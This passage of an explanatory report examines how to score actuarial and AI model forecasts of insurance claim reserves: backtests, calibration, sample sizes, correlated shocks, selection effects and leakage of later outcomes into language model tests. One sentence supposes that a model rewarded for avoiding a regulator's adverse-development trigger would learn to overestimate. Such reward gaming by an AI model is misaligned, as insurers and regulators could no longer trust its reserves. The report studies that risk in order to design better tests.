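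A single outcome can be misleading. In the last row, the narrow version of Estimate B has the best score under both rules because its mean happened to be close. Over many estimates, stating such a narrow uncertainty would worsen the forecaster's average score unless the forecaster really was that accurate. If the forecaster's true uncertainty is $3 million, stating $3 million gives an expected log score of −2.52, compared with −5.42 for stating $1 million and −2.84 for stating $6 million.

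### Formulas tested on old claims

Most of the published work consists of backtests, which apply a method to old data and compare its estimate with the outcome now known. A common measure is skill, which actuaries borrowed from weather forecasting:

skill = 1 − mean squared error / mean squared anomaly

The anomaly is the difference between an accident year's actual unpaid claims, as a share of premium, and the average share over the whole period. A skill of 100% means the estimates were perfect. A skill of zero means they were no better than multiplying each year's premium by the average share, and a negative skill means they were worse. A skill of 50% means the typical error was about 29% smaller than with that simple method, because the formula uses squared errors.

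Forray (2012), in *Looking Back to See Ahead*, credits Jing, Lebens and Lowe with bringing the measure into actuarial work. Their 2009 case study used injury claims from a US insurer's commercial motor business, the same kind as the van and lorry insurer's. They applied each formula to the data available every June from 1979 to 1998, then compared its estimate with what the claims had cost by the end of 2000. Some claims were still open, so part of the "actual" cost was an estimate. Payments made up 77% of that cost for the last valuation and more than 95% for most of the earlier ones.

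| Formula | Skill for the accident year at 42 months | Skill for the latest ten accident years together |
|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder on payments | 21% | 13% |
| Chain ladder on reported claims | 52% | 31% |
| Growth factor applied to case reserves alone | 58% | 22% |
| Chain ladder on reported claims, adjusted for changes in case reserves | 52% | 52% |

The insurer had changed how it handled claims. Average case reserves rose sharply between 1984 and 1988, even after adjusting for inflation, and a later drive to close old claims sped up payments. The payments formula projected higher costs from the faster payments, so its estimates were far too high in the early 1990s. By contrast, a chain ladder that predicted only the number of claims had a skill of 99% at 42 months, because people kept reporting accidents at the usual pace.

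The last row of the table, which is directly relevant to Estimate A, shows that adjusting for changes in case reserves raised overall skill from 31% to 52%. Skill improved at 18 and 30 months but not at 42. The van and lorry insurer's accident year is 24 months old, so it looks worth asking whether handlers have changed their case reserves. This supports giving marks for that question in a rubric, though one insurer's history isn't enough to determine how many.

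A weighted average of two chain ladder estimates, with 79.5% of the weight on the one from reported claims and 20.5% on the one from payments, had a slightly smaller mean squared error than either alone. The three actuaries calculated those weights from the same errors they used to test them, so the average would probably do less well on new data.

Forray applied 30 methods to the public filings of about 3,100 US property and casualty insurers. A program made 49 million estimates, as of each year-end from 1996 to 2009, and compared them with ultimates determined at the end of 2010. The best methods used case reserves and did not let the amount already paid directly affect the estimate of what was left to pay. One version of the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method did somewhat better than the other leading methods. The chain ladder on payments did much worse than the chain ladder on reported claims.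 Many actuaries average the two equally, but because of this gap Forray thinks the payments version deserves little or no weight in most analyses.

Forray also found that the chain ladder did relatively worse at small insurers, where a few large payments can distort the starting figure. It did relatively well in workers' compensation, where the law largely sets the pace of payments.

Median skill was often negative, even for good methods, but the benchmark uses an average that includes the outcomes, which no real forecaster could know. Forray advises using skill only to compare methods. Skill also can't reveal bias, so a tester should report the average error alongside it.

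None of these results measures an actuary's judgement. Jing, Lebens and Lowe said their tests applied the methods mechanically, without the judgement a person would usually add, and left tests of judgement for later. One of the three had given the insurer independent estimates throughout the period, so the material for such a test existed. They recommend that insurers save every method's estimate and the actuary's final selection at the time, because reconstructing old selections is slow.

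### Whether the ranges were right

The actuary Glenn Meyers tested whether statistical reserving models gave calibrated ranges. *Looking through the Rear-View Mirror* (Troyer, 2018) describes software for repeating those tests. The software fits a model to each insurer's claims for accident years 1988 to 1997, as they stood at the end of 1997. It then finds the percentile at which the later outcome fell in the model's distribution.

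One run covers 47 commercial motor insurers and uses Mack's formula, which adds a measure of uncertainty to the chain ladder. The first three outcomes fell at the 72nd, 76th and 15th percentiles of their predicted distributions. If those distributions are right, about a tenth of all outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. Too many at both ends would mean the distributions are too narrow, and too many at one end would mean the estimates are biased.

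This again tests a formula, and one personal motor insurer in Troyer's data shows how much that matters. By the end of 1997, the insurer had paid $52.8 million on that year's claims. Chain-ladder factors from its payments multiply to 4.07, which gives an ultimate of about $215 million, or 130% of premium. After ten years, the insurer had paid $113.4 million on those claims.

The data showed that first-year payments had doubled from 16% of premium for 1988 to 32% for 1997, which could mean either worse claims or faster payment. Faster payment is the more likely explanation, since the 1997 claims ended up at 69% of premium, compared with 76% for 1988. An actuary who saw a forecast of 130% would probably have asked the claims department which it was. A backtest that scores only the formula does not measure the effect of asking, so an AI model that beat the formula on this file might still do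 worse than the actuary.

Judgement would not correct every poor estimate, though. In the 2009 case study, the payments formula's projections looked reasonable on the information available at the valuations where it did worst.

Actuaries rarely score their ranges in everyday work. *Beyond our means?* (Liu, Song and Xian, 2026) describes practice in Australia and New Zealand, where actuaries regularly compare actual claims with the central estimate and judge whether the difference matters. The actuaries also estimate a distribution so that the insurer can hold a margin for uncertainty, but they mostly use it only for reporting. One obstacle to scoring the distribution is that it covers all future payments together, whereas a year later the actuary needs one for that year's payments alone.

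Liu and colleagues propose a way to derive the missing distribution from work that actuaries already do. Their method includes an allowance for systemic risks, such as legal reforms or pandemics, that affect many claims at once and may not appear in past data. They cite a 2011 study by Meyers and Shi as evidence that such risks are material in real portfolios. Applying the method to an AI model would mean recording a range for next year's payments as well as for the ultimate claims cost.

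### Forecasts that people chose

The most thorough published scoring of actuarial forecasts shaped by human choices concerns Social Security, the US public pension and disability programme, whose trustees publish projections every year. Meyerson (2015), in *Uncertainty in Financial Projections of Social Security*, explains that the programme's actuaries run the models and advise on the assumptions, but the trustees set them. The projections therefore reflect a group's judgement, and their score can't be attributed to one actuary.

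Kashin, King and Soneji (2015), in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*, compared decades of the Administration's projections with what happened. The actuaries' method for forecasting death rates appears to have involved 210 interrelated subjective decisions, later reduced to 150. The financial forecasts were roughly unbiased until about 2000, but after that they were increasingly biased towards making the programme look healthier than it turned out to be.

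Life expectancy was part of the reason. The 2005 report projected that a man aged 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years, but the figure turned out to be 17.9. Kashin and colleagues estimated that this led to about 151,000 more male beneficiaries than the actuaries had expected.

The ranges did badly too. Only one of the 29 that the trustees published for male life expectancy at 65 in 2010 contained the outcome. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 29 were forecasts of the same number. The trustees also described outcomes beyond the ranges only as unlikely, without giving a probability, so nobody can calculate a log score. An insurer that records an AI model's "low" and "high" estimates without the probability that the outcome will fall between them won't be able to calculate one either.

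The programme's actuaries replied in *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports* (Goss, Wade and colleagues, 2015). They wrote that death rates began to fall faster after about 1999, so projections based largely on earlier experience underestimated the gains in life expectancy. Projections from around 2013 reflect the faster improvement more fully.

Both sides accept that the projections were too low and that the trend had changed, but they differ on how quickly the forecasters should have responded. Kashin and colleagues point out that outside advisers had repeatedly recommended assuming faster gains, and that the errors continued for years. In an article carried by the Manhattan Institute, a trustee then in office conceded that the case on life expectancy was compelling. The actuaries' explanation is reasonable for the first few misses, when a faster decline in mortality might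 have been temporary, but less convincing for the later ones, because by then the earlier errors were evidence that the assumption needed to change.

Whether the errors mattered depends on how the estimates are used. Meyerson reports estimates that faster gains in life expectancy would exhaust the programme's trust funds only one or two years sooner. But Congress also uses the actuaries' estimates to judge proposed reforms, and Kashin and colleagues found that 42% of these assessments since 2000 predicted a change smaller than the average forecasting error.

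### When US actuaries must explain a run of misses

US insurers also have to publish how their past reserves turned out, so the figure that people finally chose can be scored. If the misses are large and frequent, the insurer's appointed actuary, who gives the formal opinion on its reserves, has to explain them. This rule appears in draft 2026 edits to guidance from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state regulators. NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026) requires an explanation when adverse development over one year has exceeded 5% of the previous year's surplus (assets minus liabilities) in at least three of the past five years. The actuary must then describe the parts of the reserve, or the management decisions, that contributed most.

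For an insurer with a surplus of $50 million, the threshold is $2.5 million. A year in which it raised its total reserve for past accident years by $3.0 million would count as one of the three. An insurer with a surplus of $100 million could make the same $3.0 million underestimate every year and never have to explain it. The rule tests whether errors threaten the insurer, so it is a weak test of bias. It also doesn't count reserves that are too high, so an AI model rewarded for avoiding the trigger would learn to overestimate.

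The published reserve is management's figure, which may differ from the actuary's. Suppose management booked $16.8 million for the van and lorry insurer, the actuary estimated $18.0 million, and the amount still to pay turned out to be $19.0 million. The actuary's estimate was $1.0 million short, but a score based on the accounts would attribute the booked reserve's full $2.2 million shortfall to the actuary. A July 2026 draft of NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance on Property and Casualty Statutory Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2026) suggests that the actuary compare development in the booked reserve with the change in the actuary's own estimate, and say whether the problem is confined to one or two kinds of business.

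The actuary who explains why earlier estimates were wrong may not be the one who made them. The *Property and Casualty Practice Note* (2008) offered sample wording for a newly appointed actuary who had read the earlier reports and worked out why the reserves had fallen short. A tester who wants to score individual judgement therefore needs to know who made each estimate.

Regulators keep these explanations confidential, so outside researchers can't use them to compare actuaries. The insurer has better material, because each year's actuarial report must show how the actuary's estimates changed from the previous report, and the insurer must keep the supporting papers for seven years. An insurer that began tracking an AI model's estimates now could test its scoring method on its own actuaries' old estimates while it waited for the outcomes. For injury claims that take a decade to settle, it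 would have to keep the papers longer than the rules require.

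## How delay, chance and selection weaken the outcome signal

An insurer that keeps every estimate until the claims settle will still learn less than it might hope about the judgement behind each one. The final cost may not be known until after the estimator has left, and luck and other people's decisions will also have affected it. Some of these problems are easy to fix, but others require more years of claims data than most insurers can collect.

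### Years of waiting

US liability insurance shows how long the wait can be. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Persistent Adverse Reserve Development* covers accident years 2016 to 2024 for commercial motor liability across the whole industry and for "other liability" at 20 insurers that mainly cover the top layers of very large claims. "Other liability" includes most claims against businesses apart from motor, medical and product claims. In both kinds of business, insurers raised their published loss ratios (the estimated ultimate as a share of premium) almost every calendar year.

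Pipkorn, Kline and Brown (2026), in *When the Past No Longer Predicts the Future*, follow 20 large commercial motor insurers. At the end of 2017, these insurers put the ultimate for accident year 2016 at 72% of premium. By the end of 2024 they had raised it to 79%, and it may still change. A chain ladder on the 2017 data gave 77%. A tester who took the insurers' own 2017 figure as the outcome would have marked the chain ladder five points too high. Against the 2024 figure it was two points too low, and the insurers were seven points too low. (Pooling 20 large insurers makes the chain ladder unusually steady, so it would do less well at most single companies.)

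The revisions continued in 2025, when insurers added $7.3 billion to their reserves for past years in other liability and $1.8 billion in commercial motor, according to NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026). Both lines may be improving. Insurers added $9.98 billion for other liability in 2024, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *US liability lines report significant adverse reserve development in 2024* (2025), and Hemenway (2026) reports in *Some Trends Signal Potential Hope for US Commercial Auto* that commercial motor's adverse development was the lowest in ten years.

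But the corrections now fall on newer accident years. Carrier Management (2026) reports that more than half of the total for other liability came from 2021 to 2023, while the oldest years' share fell from 77.9% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2025. In *P&C industry's best half in years hides a casualty problem*, Rosanes reports that the rating agency AM Best traces the commercial motor shortfall largely to 2023 and 2024. An estimate for one of those years that looked accurate in 2024 may no longer do so.

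Personal motor insurers have made the opposite error and reserved too much. They cut their liability reserves for past years by $6.5 billion in 2025, according to NAIC figures. Insurance Journal reports that the research firm Assured Research thinks the remaining reserves were still $12.0 billion too high at the end of that year, up from $1.9 billion a year earlier. The firm's president, William Wilt, explains that prices rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and claims then fell, partly because drivers became reluctant to report small accidents. An AI model that always estimated high would therefore have seemed prudent in commercial liability but too cautious in personal motor, so a test needs to cover both.

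AI models stay in use for much less time than these claims take to settle. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after about 16 months, according to a company table quoted in the forum thread *Clarification needed*. Anthropic retired the May 2025 version of Claude Opus 4 after about 13 months, according to the blog post *Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Retire June 15*. At that rate, an insurer would have used five or six models between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, and the score for the first would apply to a model it could no longer buy.

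An insurer can avoid this by testing an open-weight model, which it can store and run for as long as it likes. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. That helps an outside tester only if Anthropic lets the tester run them.

The insurer can also score the AI's predictions of outcomes that are known sooner, such as next year's payments or the cost of vehicle repairs. But skill at predicting repair bills may not carry over to injury claims. Reviews and revisions of an estimate also give earlier evidence, but it is less direct.

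### How many outcomes a tester needs

Suppose an estimator is sound, meaning right on average, and outcomes vary around its estimates with a standard deviation (σ) of 10%. A second estimator is always 5% lower. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this bias (*b*), and accepts a 5% chance of accusing a sound estimator. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the number of outcomes needed is:

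n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / b)² = 7.85 × (10 / 5)² = 31.4

The tester therefore needs 32 outcomes. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false accusation and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

Showing that the biased estimator has a worse squared error takes four times as many. If an outcome lands a distance *e* above the sound estimate, the gap between the two squared errors is:

(e + b)² − e² = b² + 2be

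On average the gap is b², but luck moves it up and down with a standard deviation of 2bσ. Putting these into the same formula gives:

n = 7.85 × (2bσ / b²)² = 7.85 × (2 × 10 / 5)² = 125.6

That is 126 outcomes. The direct test for bias needs fewer because it compares the average error with zero, the value expected of a sound estimator. A comparison of squared errors must detect an effect only half as large amid the same random variation.

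The biased estimator has the better score 40% of the time after one outcome, 19% of the time after 12 and 8% of the time after 32. An insurer that only has to choose between two models might accept that much uncertainty, but a claim that one model is better needs stronger evidence.

Chance also affects training. In DeepSeek's method, the developer would score all 16 responses to a claims file against the same final cost. If an unlucky court award pushed that cost up by 10%, the responses that had guessed too high would get the best scores, and the model would shift towards guessing high. Good and bad luck would roughly cancel out over thousands of unrelated files, but the developer would need that many settled files.

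The tester could reduce the luck in each outcome by capping every claim at, say, $250,000, then asking for an estimate of the ultimate capped cost and scoring it against the actual capped cost. If the cap lowered the standard deviation from 10% to 6%, the number of outcomes needed would fall from 32 to 12, and from 126 to 46. However, the test would then ignore most of the cost of the largest claims. The NAIC names jury awards of $10 million or more as one of the main reasons liability costs are rising, so a model could pass the capped test and still miss a major problem for insurers.

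### When many books share one shock

If a large insurer divides its business into 32 books, such as vans in Ohio and lorries in Texas, the 32 outcomes it collects in a year are not independent, because the same events affect many books at once. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a finding by Sedgwick, a claims-handling company, that lawyers represented 69% of motor liability claimants in 2020 and 92% in 2024. An actuary who missed that change would have set reserves too low in most of the 32 books, and a tester who treated each shortfall as a separate failure would be counting one mistake many times.

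If every pair of books has the same correlation ρ, and all have the same standard deviation, the books carry as much information about the average error as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.2) = 4.4

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The last column of the table also assumes that one year's shocks are unrelated to the next year's.

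| Correlation | Effective number for 32 books | Limit with unlimited books | Accident years needed to detect a 5% bias with 32 books |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | None | 1 |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 17 |

If the outcomes of different books in the same year have a correlation of 0.2, even a thousand books from that year provide less information than five independent outcomes. Ranking the two estimators by squared error would take 29 accident years, and the tester would then have to wait for the last of them to settle.

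These figures are probably too low, because consecutive years appear to be related. Forray and Ballweg (2013), in *Peaks and Troughs*, found that US insurers' reserves were wrong in the same direction for years at a time. The reserves were too low for accident years in the early 1980s, too high for about a decade, and too low again from the late 1990s to 2002. At the end of 2000 the industry held $353.6 billion in reserves, which turned out to be at least $100.8 billion too little.

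Forray and Ballweg attribute perhaps half of the variation to the actuarial methods themselves, but this is a loose estimate because the share ranged from 7% to 89% depending on the method. It still gives a reason to expect shared errors when many people use the same technique. If many insurers adopted the same AI model, their errors would probably become more alike, and each insurer's results would add less to what the others already knew.

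However, insurers can revise their reserves in different directions in the same year. Of 20 companies writing other liability in 2025, half raised their reserves for past years and half lowered them, according to Carrier Management. Personal and commercial motor also moved in opposite directions that year. A tester will learn more from 32 outcomes spread over several insurers, lines and accident years than from 32 taken from a single insurer, line and accident year.

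Another remedy is to subtract the year's average error from the error on each book. This removes a shock that hit every book equally, and tests whether the model predicted which books would do worse than the rest. It also removes any bias common to all the books, so a model whose estimates were all 5% too low would appear unbiased. The tester has to measure that shared bias separately, and only data from more years will improve the measurement.

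### Claims appear only on policies sold

If an AI model advises against insuring a haulage firm and the underwriter declines it, nobody at the insurer learns what claims the firm would have made. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would miss trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may also have noticed something that is not in the file, so released defendants may be safer than jailed ones with identical records. Similarly, an underwriter may have visited the haulage firm's yard and seen something that is not in its file.

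One remedy for selection uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose an insurer assigns applications to its underwriters at random. The most lenient accepts 90% and a stricter colleague accepts 70%. The tester takes the applications the lenient underwriter accepted, for which the insurer has claims data, and has the model reject the riskiest until 70% of that underwriter's original applications remain. If the policies the model kept produced fewer claims than the strict underwriter's, the model chose better.

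The comparison fails if the insurer sends difficult applications to its senior staff, because the two piles differ from the start. It also leaves out the 10% that even the lenient underwriter turned down. To learn about those, the insurer would have to accept a few at random and pay their claims.

Competition distorts the evidence on prices as well. Suppose five insurers estimate the cost of the same policy. Each is right on average, their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10%, they all add the same margin, and the customer takes the cheapest quote. The winning estimate will be 11.6% below the true cost on average, or 5.6% below if only two insurers compete. Economists call this the winner's curse, because a bidder is most likely to win when its estimate is too low.

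A tester who looked only at the policies sold would conclude that a sound model had a serious bias. The losses are real, so a model that sets prices should allow for the winner's curse, and it is fair to penalise one that doesn't. But to test how well a model estimates costs, the insurer should save every quote, including those customers refused. It can then see how far the accepted quotes differ from the rest, although it won't know the claims cost of the policies it lost unless rival insurers pool their data.

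This kind of selection affects reserving much less. By the time an actuary estimates a reserve, the insurer has already sold the policies, and it will see their claims whichever figure the actuary picks.

### Estimates that change what happens next

An estimate can change the result it is later judged against. Suppose an AI model forecasts $2.0 million of claims from a fleet of lorries. The insurer responds by requiring cameras and regular maintenance, and the claims come to $1.4 million. The forecast now looks 43% too high, though it may have been a good estimate of claims without those measures. Such measures could plausibly reduce claims, since AM Best told Hemenway that fleets with better monitoring and maintenance have had fewer preventable accidents.

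Price changes also alter who the customers are. Rosanes (2026), in *Selective’s casualty reserves stabilize as it prices out weaker commercial accounts*, describes a US insurer whose commercial retention has fallen to 82%. A forecast for its earlier customers would have no matching outcome, because some have left. Compared with the claims of those who stayed, the forecast would probably look too high, because the insurer priced out weaker accounts.

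In reserving, estimates feed into later estimates. Insurance Thought Leadership points out that if the loss ratios estimated for older accident years were too low, an expected loss ratio based on them starts too low as well. An insurer that booked an AI model's figures and then scored the model against its own books a year later would partly be comparing the model with itself, so the errors would look small until the claims were paid.

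Reserves also affect prices and therefore which customers the insurer attracts. Wilt expects the falling estimates in personal motor to make rate cuts more likely. If any drivers switch insurer as a result, their claims would become part of the next outcome.

Running the model alongside the actuary without using its estimates prevents most of this, but it can't show what would happen if the insurer acted on them. To test that, the insurer could use the model in randomly chosen regions and compare their results with those of the other regions. The regions would share many shocks, so the trial would have to run for several years unless the effect was large.

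### Whose decision the loss ratio reflects

Tesora's example of a wrong trend shows how hard it is to trace a result to its cause. The 4.2% trend would leave the premium about 7% too low after three years, so a planned loss ratio of 65% would become 70%. A sales team that took 7% off a correct price would have the same effect. From the loss ratio alone, a tester cannot tell whether to correct the model or the sales team. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem, the task of working out which of many earlier choices deserves the reward or the blame.

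Results for a calendar year reflect even more decisions. Commercial motor had a combined ratio (claims and expenses as a share of premium) of 102.6% in 2025, down from 107.2% in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *AM Best Maintains Stable Outlook for US Commercial Lines Despite Concerns* (2026). These figures include revisions to earlier accident years, so if an insurer introduced a pricing model in 2025, its combined ratio for that year would also reflect mistakes made before the model was in use.

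Reinsurance can hide a reserving error in an insurer's accounts. In 2025 CNA reported $185 million of adverse development, but also $112.1 million of income from a contract that covers shortfalls in old reserves. Risk & Insurance's *Liability Insurers Face Unexpected Reserve Headwinds in Recent Years* (2026) takes the figures from S&P, which notes that such contracts soften the effect on earnings without changing the estimated cost of the claims. A tester should therefore score a reserve against claims before reinsurance.

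Managers can change the figure too. Insurance Thought Leadership attributes recent shortfalls partly to managers' optimism, because some found it hard to believe that large price rises had not fixed the business. Forray and Ballweg describe an earlier study of commercial motor for accident years 1995 to 2001, in which insurers' published loss ratios were consistently lower than those from standard actuarial methods, and further from the eventual cost. The study could not determine whether the insurers had used worse methods or had adjusted good estimates badly.

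Better records solve much of this. If the insurer saves the model's selected trend, the actuary's changes to it, the approved price and the price customers paid, the tester can recalculate the loss ratio without the discount. If the recalculated ratio returns to 65%, the discount explains the miss. The tester can also compare the 4.2% trend with the growth in claims costs, which the sales team's discounts do not affect.

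### Judging a decision by its luck

People who know how a decision turned out tend to grade it by the result. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), which reports five experiments with students. In one case, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the doctor's thinking better when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, although the odds were the same in both versions. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

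An expert grading a reserve report could make the same mistake. If the grader knows that the van and lorry insurer's claims cost $31.0 million, the argument that litigation was taking longer will seem obvious, and Estimate A will look careless even if the claims manager's records supported it at the time.

The students had all the information the doctor had, so the death told them nothing more about the decision. A grader, however, often knows less than the actuary did, so a bad result may be a sign that the actuary overlooked something, but one result is weak evidence of this. Suppose half of all actuaries are sound, half estimate 5% too low, and outcomes again vary by 10%. The final cost was 7.6% above Estimate A, which raises the probability that its actuary is one of the low ones from 50% to only 56%.

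The insurer can avoid the bias by having experts grade the reasoning before anyone knows the outcome, or by hiding the outcome from them afterwards. It can then add the error to the estimator's record as one result among many. Hiding the outcome is harder when an AI judge grades old cases, because the judge may have learned from its training data how those cases turned out.

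## Replaying past data and simulated claims for testing and training

A tester who can't wait for new claims to settle can backtest an AI model on claims that settled long ago, as actuaries do with their formulas. The tester deletes every figure after a chosen date from an old claims table, asks for an estimate from what remains and compares it with the full table. Unlike a formula, which uses only the numbers the tester gives it, a language model may have been trained on text about the years that followed.

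### The public claims tables

US insurers report their claims by accident year in Schedule P of the annual statement they file with regulators. Meyers and Shi, in *Loss Reserving Data Pulled from NAIC Schedule P*, describe a research version that anyone can download from the Casualty Actuarial Society. It covers six lines: personal motor, commercial motor, workers' compensation, medical malpractice, product liability and other liability. An estimator would see only half of the data, which shows accident years 1988 to 1997 as they stood at the end of 1997. Meyers and Shi filled in the other half from later filings, up to the one for 2006, so each accident year has ten years of history. In 2026 the society added accident years 1998 to 2007, according to its *Research Resources*.

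The chain ladder on payments greatly overestimated 1997 claims for the personal motor insurer in Troyer's data. It also overestimated accident year 1996, giving an ultimate of $199.3 million when the completed table shows $133.5 million after ten years. A tester could give an AI model the same half-table and score its answer within minutes. The data also include the total reserve each insurer had booked at the end of 1997, so the tester could compare the model's estimate with management's as well as the formula's.

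The second batch of accident years makes the test fairer. US reserves were too high for about a decade and then too low from the late 1990s, so a model that tends to estimate high or low could do well at a single valuation date by luck. Testing it at a second date, such as the end of 2007, would help to reveal that bias.

But the tables contain little of what a working actuary would use. They give the insurer's name, premiums, payments, reported losses and the reserves held for claims not yet reported or likely to grow. They omit claim counts, closure rates, handlers' notes and records of changes in the business. The claims are also net of reinsurance, which can hide a reserving error. Neither a model nor an actuary could tell from such a table why growth factors had jumped. A Schedule P backtest therefore measures how well a model extrapolates from a table, which is the part of reserving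 that formulas already do.

More computing power may add little to that part. *One-Shot Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) tested a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on accident insurance claims whose later payments were known. It concluded that the extra complexity was not fully justified, partly because each claim's history had so few entries.

### How the outcome reaches the model

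Leakage is knowledge of the outcome that reaches the model through its training data or the prompt, most directly from the table itself. The Schedule P files have been public, with company names, since at least 2011, and Troyer's slides, which are on an open web page, show both halves of the personal motor insurer's table.

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that GPT-4o could recall some stock index levels exactly and unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. It recalled share prices better for prominent companies and recent periods, so it would probably remember less about one insurer's payments in 1997. A tester can check whether a model remembers those payments by giving it the insurer's name, but not the rest of the table, and asking it to fill in the missing half.

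A model can also use later events without remembering any insurer's figures. When it is asked for a reserve as of the end of 2019, its training data includes the pandemic that was about to close courts and empty roads. When it is asked for one as of the end of 2020, it might choose a higher growth factor because its training data includes the claims inflation that followed, a reason no actuary had at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained on text about the 2008 crash may classify the article as negative, though a reader in 2007 would have called it optimistic.

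Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010 and asked it whether quarterly US growth had exceeded 2.5%. Its accuracy was 97.6% for quarters before that cutoff and 98.0% for quarters after it. For quarters after its training data actually ended, its accuracy was 40%.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) use a different check in *Fake Date Tests*. They give a model two prompts with the same economic statistics and the same instruction to ignore later events. One prompt gives the current date as, say, 2005, and the other gives a date long after the model's release. A model that followed the instruction would make similar forecasts both times. None of the models they tested passed. A tester could do the same with a claims table, dating it 1997 in one prompt and decades later in another.

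*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks that are harder to notice. Sometimes the choice of questions gives away the answer. If someone in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, and the question must already have an answer, the answer can only be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one test set were trivial for this kind of reason. Schedule P has a similar flaw, because Meyers and Shi kept only insurers with complete records in the later filings. A model that knows this can infer that the insurer did not collapse soon after 1997, which makes a disastrous shortfall in its reserves less likely.

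Web search can also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to pages from before 2020, and got pages about US politics because the search engine's rankings reflected the date's association with the 2021 Capitol riot. An AI agent researching an insurer could similarly find old pages that rank highly only because the insurer later announced a reserve shortfall.

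Old figures may also have changed since the valuation date. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that models mix first-published economic statistics with later revisions. A model that did this with loss ratios would be using corrections made after the valuation date.

### How much a partial memory is worth

Even a faint memory can improve a score a lot. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The squared error then falls by this share:

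1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Estimate A of the van and lorry insurer's ultimate claims cost was $28.8 million, and the claims eventually cost $31.0 million. If a vague memory of rising awards raised the estimate to $29.9 million, the error would halve to $1.1 million and the squared error would fall by 75%.

To test the idea, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on documents that were identical except that one copy's stated how the events had turned out. One such document per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The gain was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. In reserving, leakage would therefore help a model most in the years when estimates made without hindsight were badly wrong, which are the years a tester most wants to learn from.

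The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this can mislead. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised, and four still did significantly better on the earlier of these events. Training data are legitimately more informative about the months near the cutoff, so a drop in scores can look like leakage when there is none.

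Their remedy is to look for a sudden jump in scores at the cutoff, or to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have been trained on the outcomes. They found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 but no significant leakage in five other models that the usual check would have flagged, though they could have missed small effects. Neither method works with Schedule P and current models. Even accident year 2007 was ten years old by the end of 2017, so no outcomes fall after the cutoff, and no recent model is certain not to have been trained on the data.

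### Disguises, private files and older models

A tester can hide the insurer's identity. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) reports that a small OpenAI model could still name 67% of companies after one method had removed identifying details from their earnings calls, but only 9% after a stronger method. The stronger method also removes more of the text, which may include facts the model needs.

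Numbers are easier to disguise. The tester can delete the name and multiply every dollar figure by the same secret number, which leaves the growth factors unchanged. Replacing 1997 with "year 10" would also hide the period, but then the model couldn't use what an actuary in 1997 knew about inflation and court decisions.

An insurer's private files were never on the web, so they avoid the problem of published tables, and they can supply the missing context. The insurer could use them to rebuild what its actuary had at an old valuation date, including the claims manager's memos. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) proposes running such a backtest with and without the text of claims files, to see whether the notes show rising costs earlier than the payments do. The comparison is useful even if the model knows about later events, provided that knowledge helps it about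 equally in both versions. But the knowledge may help more when the text is included, because a note that mentions a lawyer could lead the model to use what it learned in training about later litigation costs.

A tester can check the model's reasoning for knowledge of later events. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's explanation into separate claims and dates each one. In a reserve report dated 2019, this would flag a sentence about a trend that began in 2021. It would miss a model that raised its growth factor because of the trend but gave another reason.

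Models trained only on text from before a chosen date avoid the problem because they have not seen what happened afterwards. Eliseev and Seleznev write that these models are costly to build and that existing ones are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern models. If a small model failed on a 1997 file, we would learn little about what Claude or GPT could do with the same evidence.

### Questions without answers yet

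The safest test uses questions about events that haven't happened. ForecastBench does this continuously, taking its questions from prediction markets and from data series such as economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests.

In July 2026, a system from Cassi AI led the main ForecastBench ranking. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that this system and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

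The institute acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, though it planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

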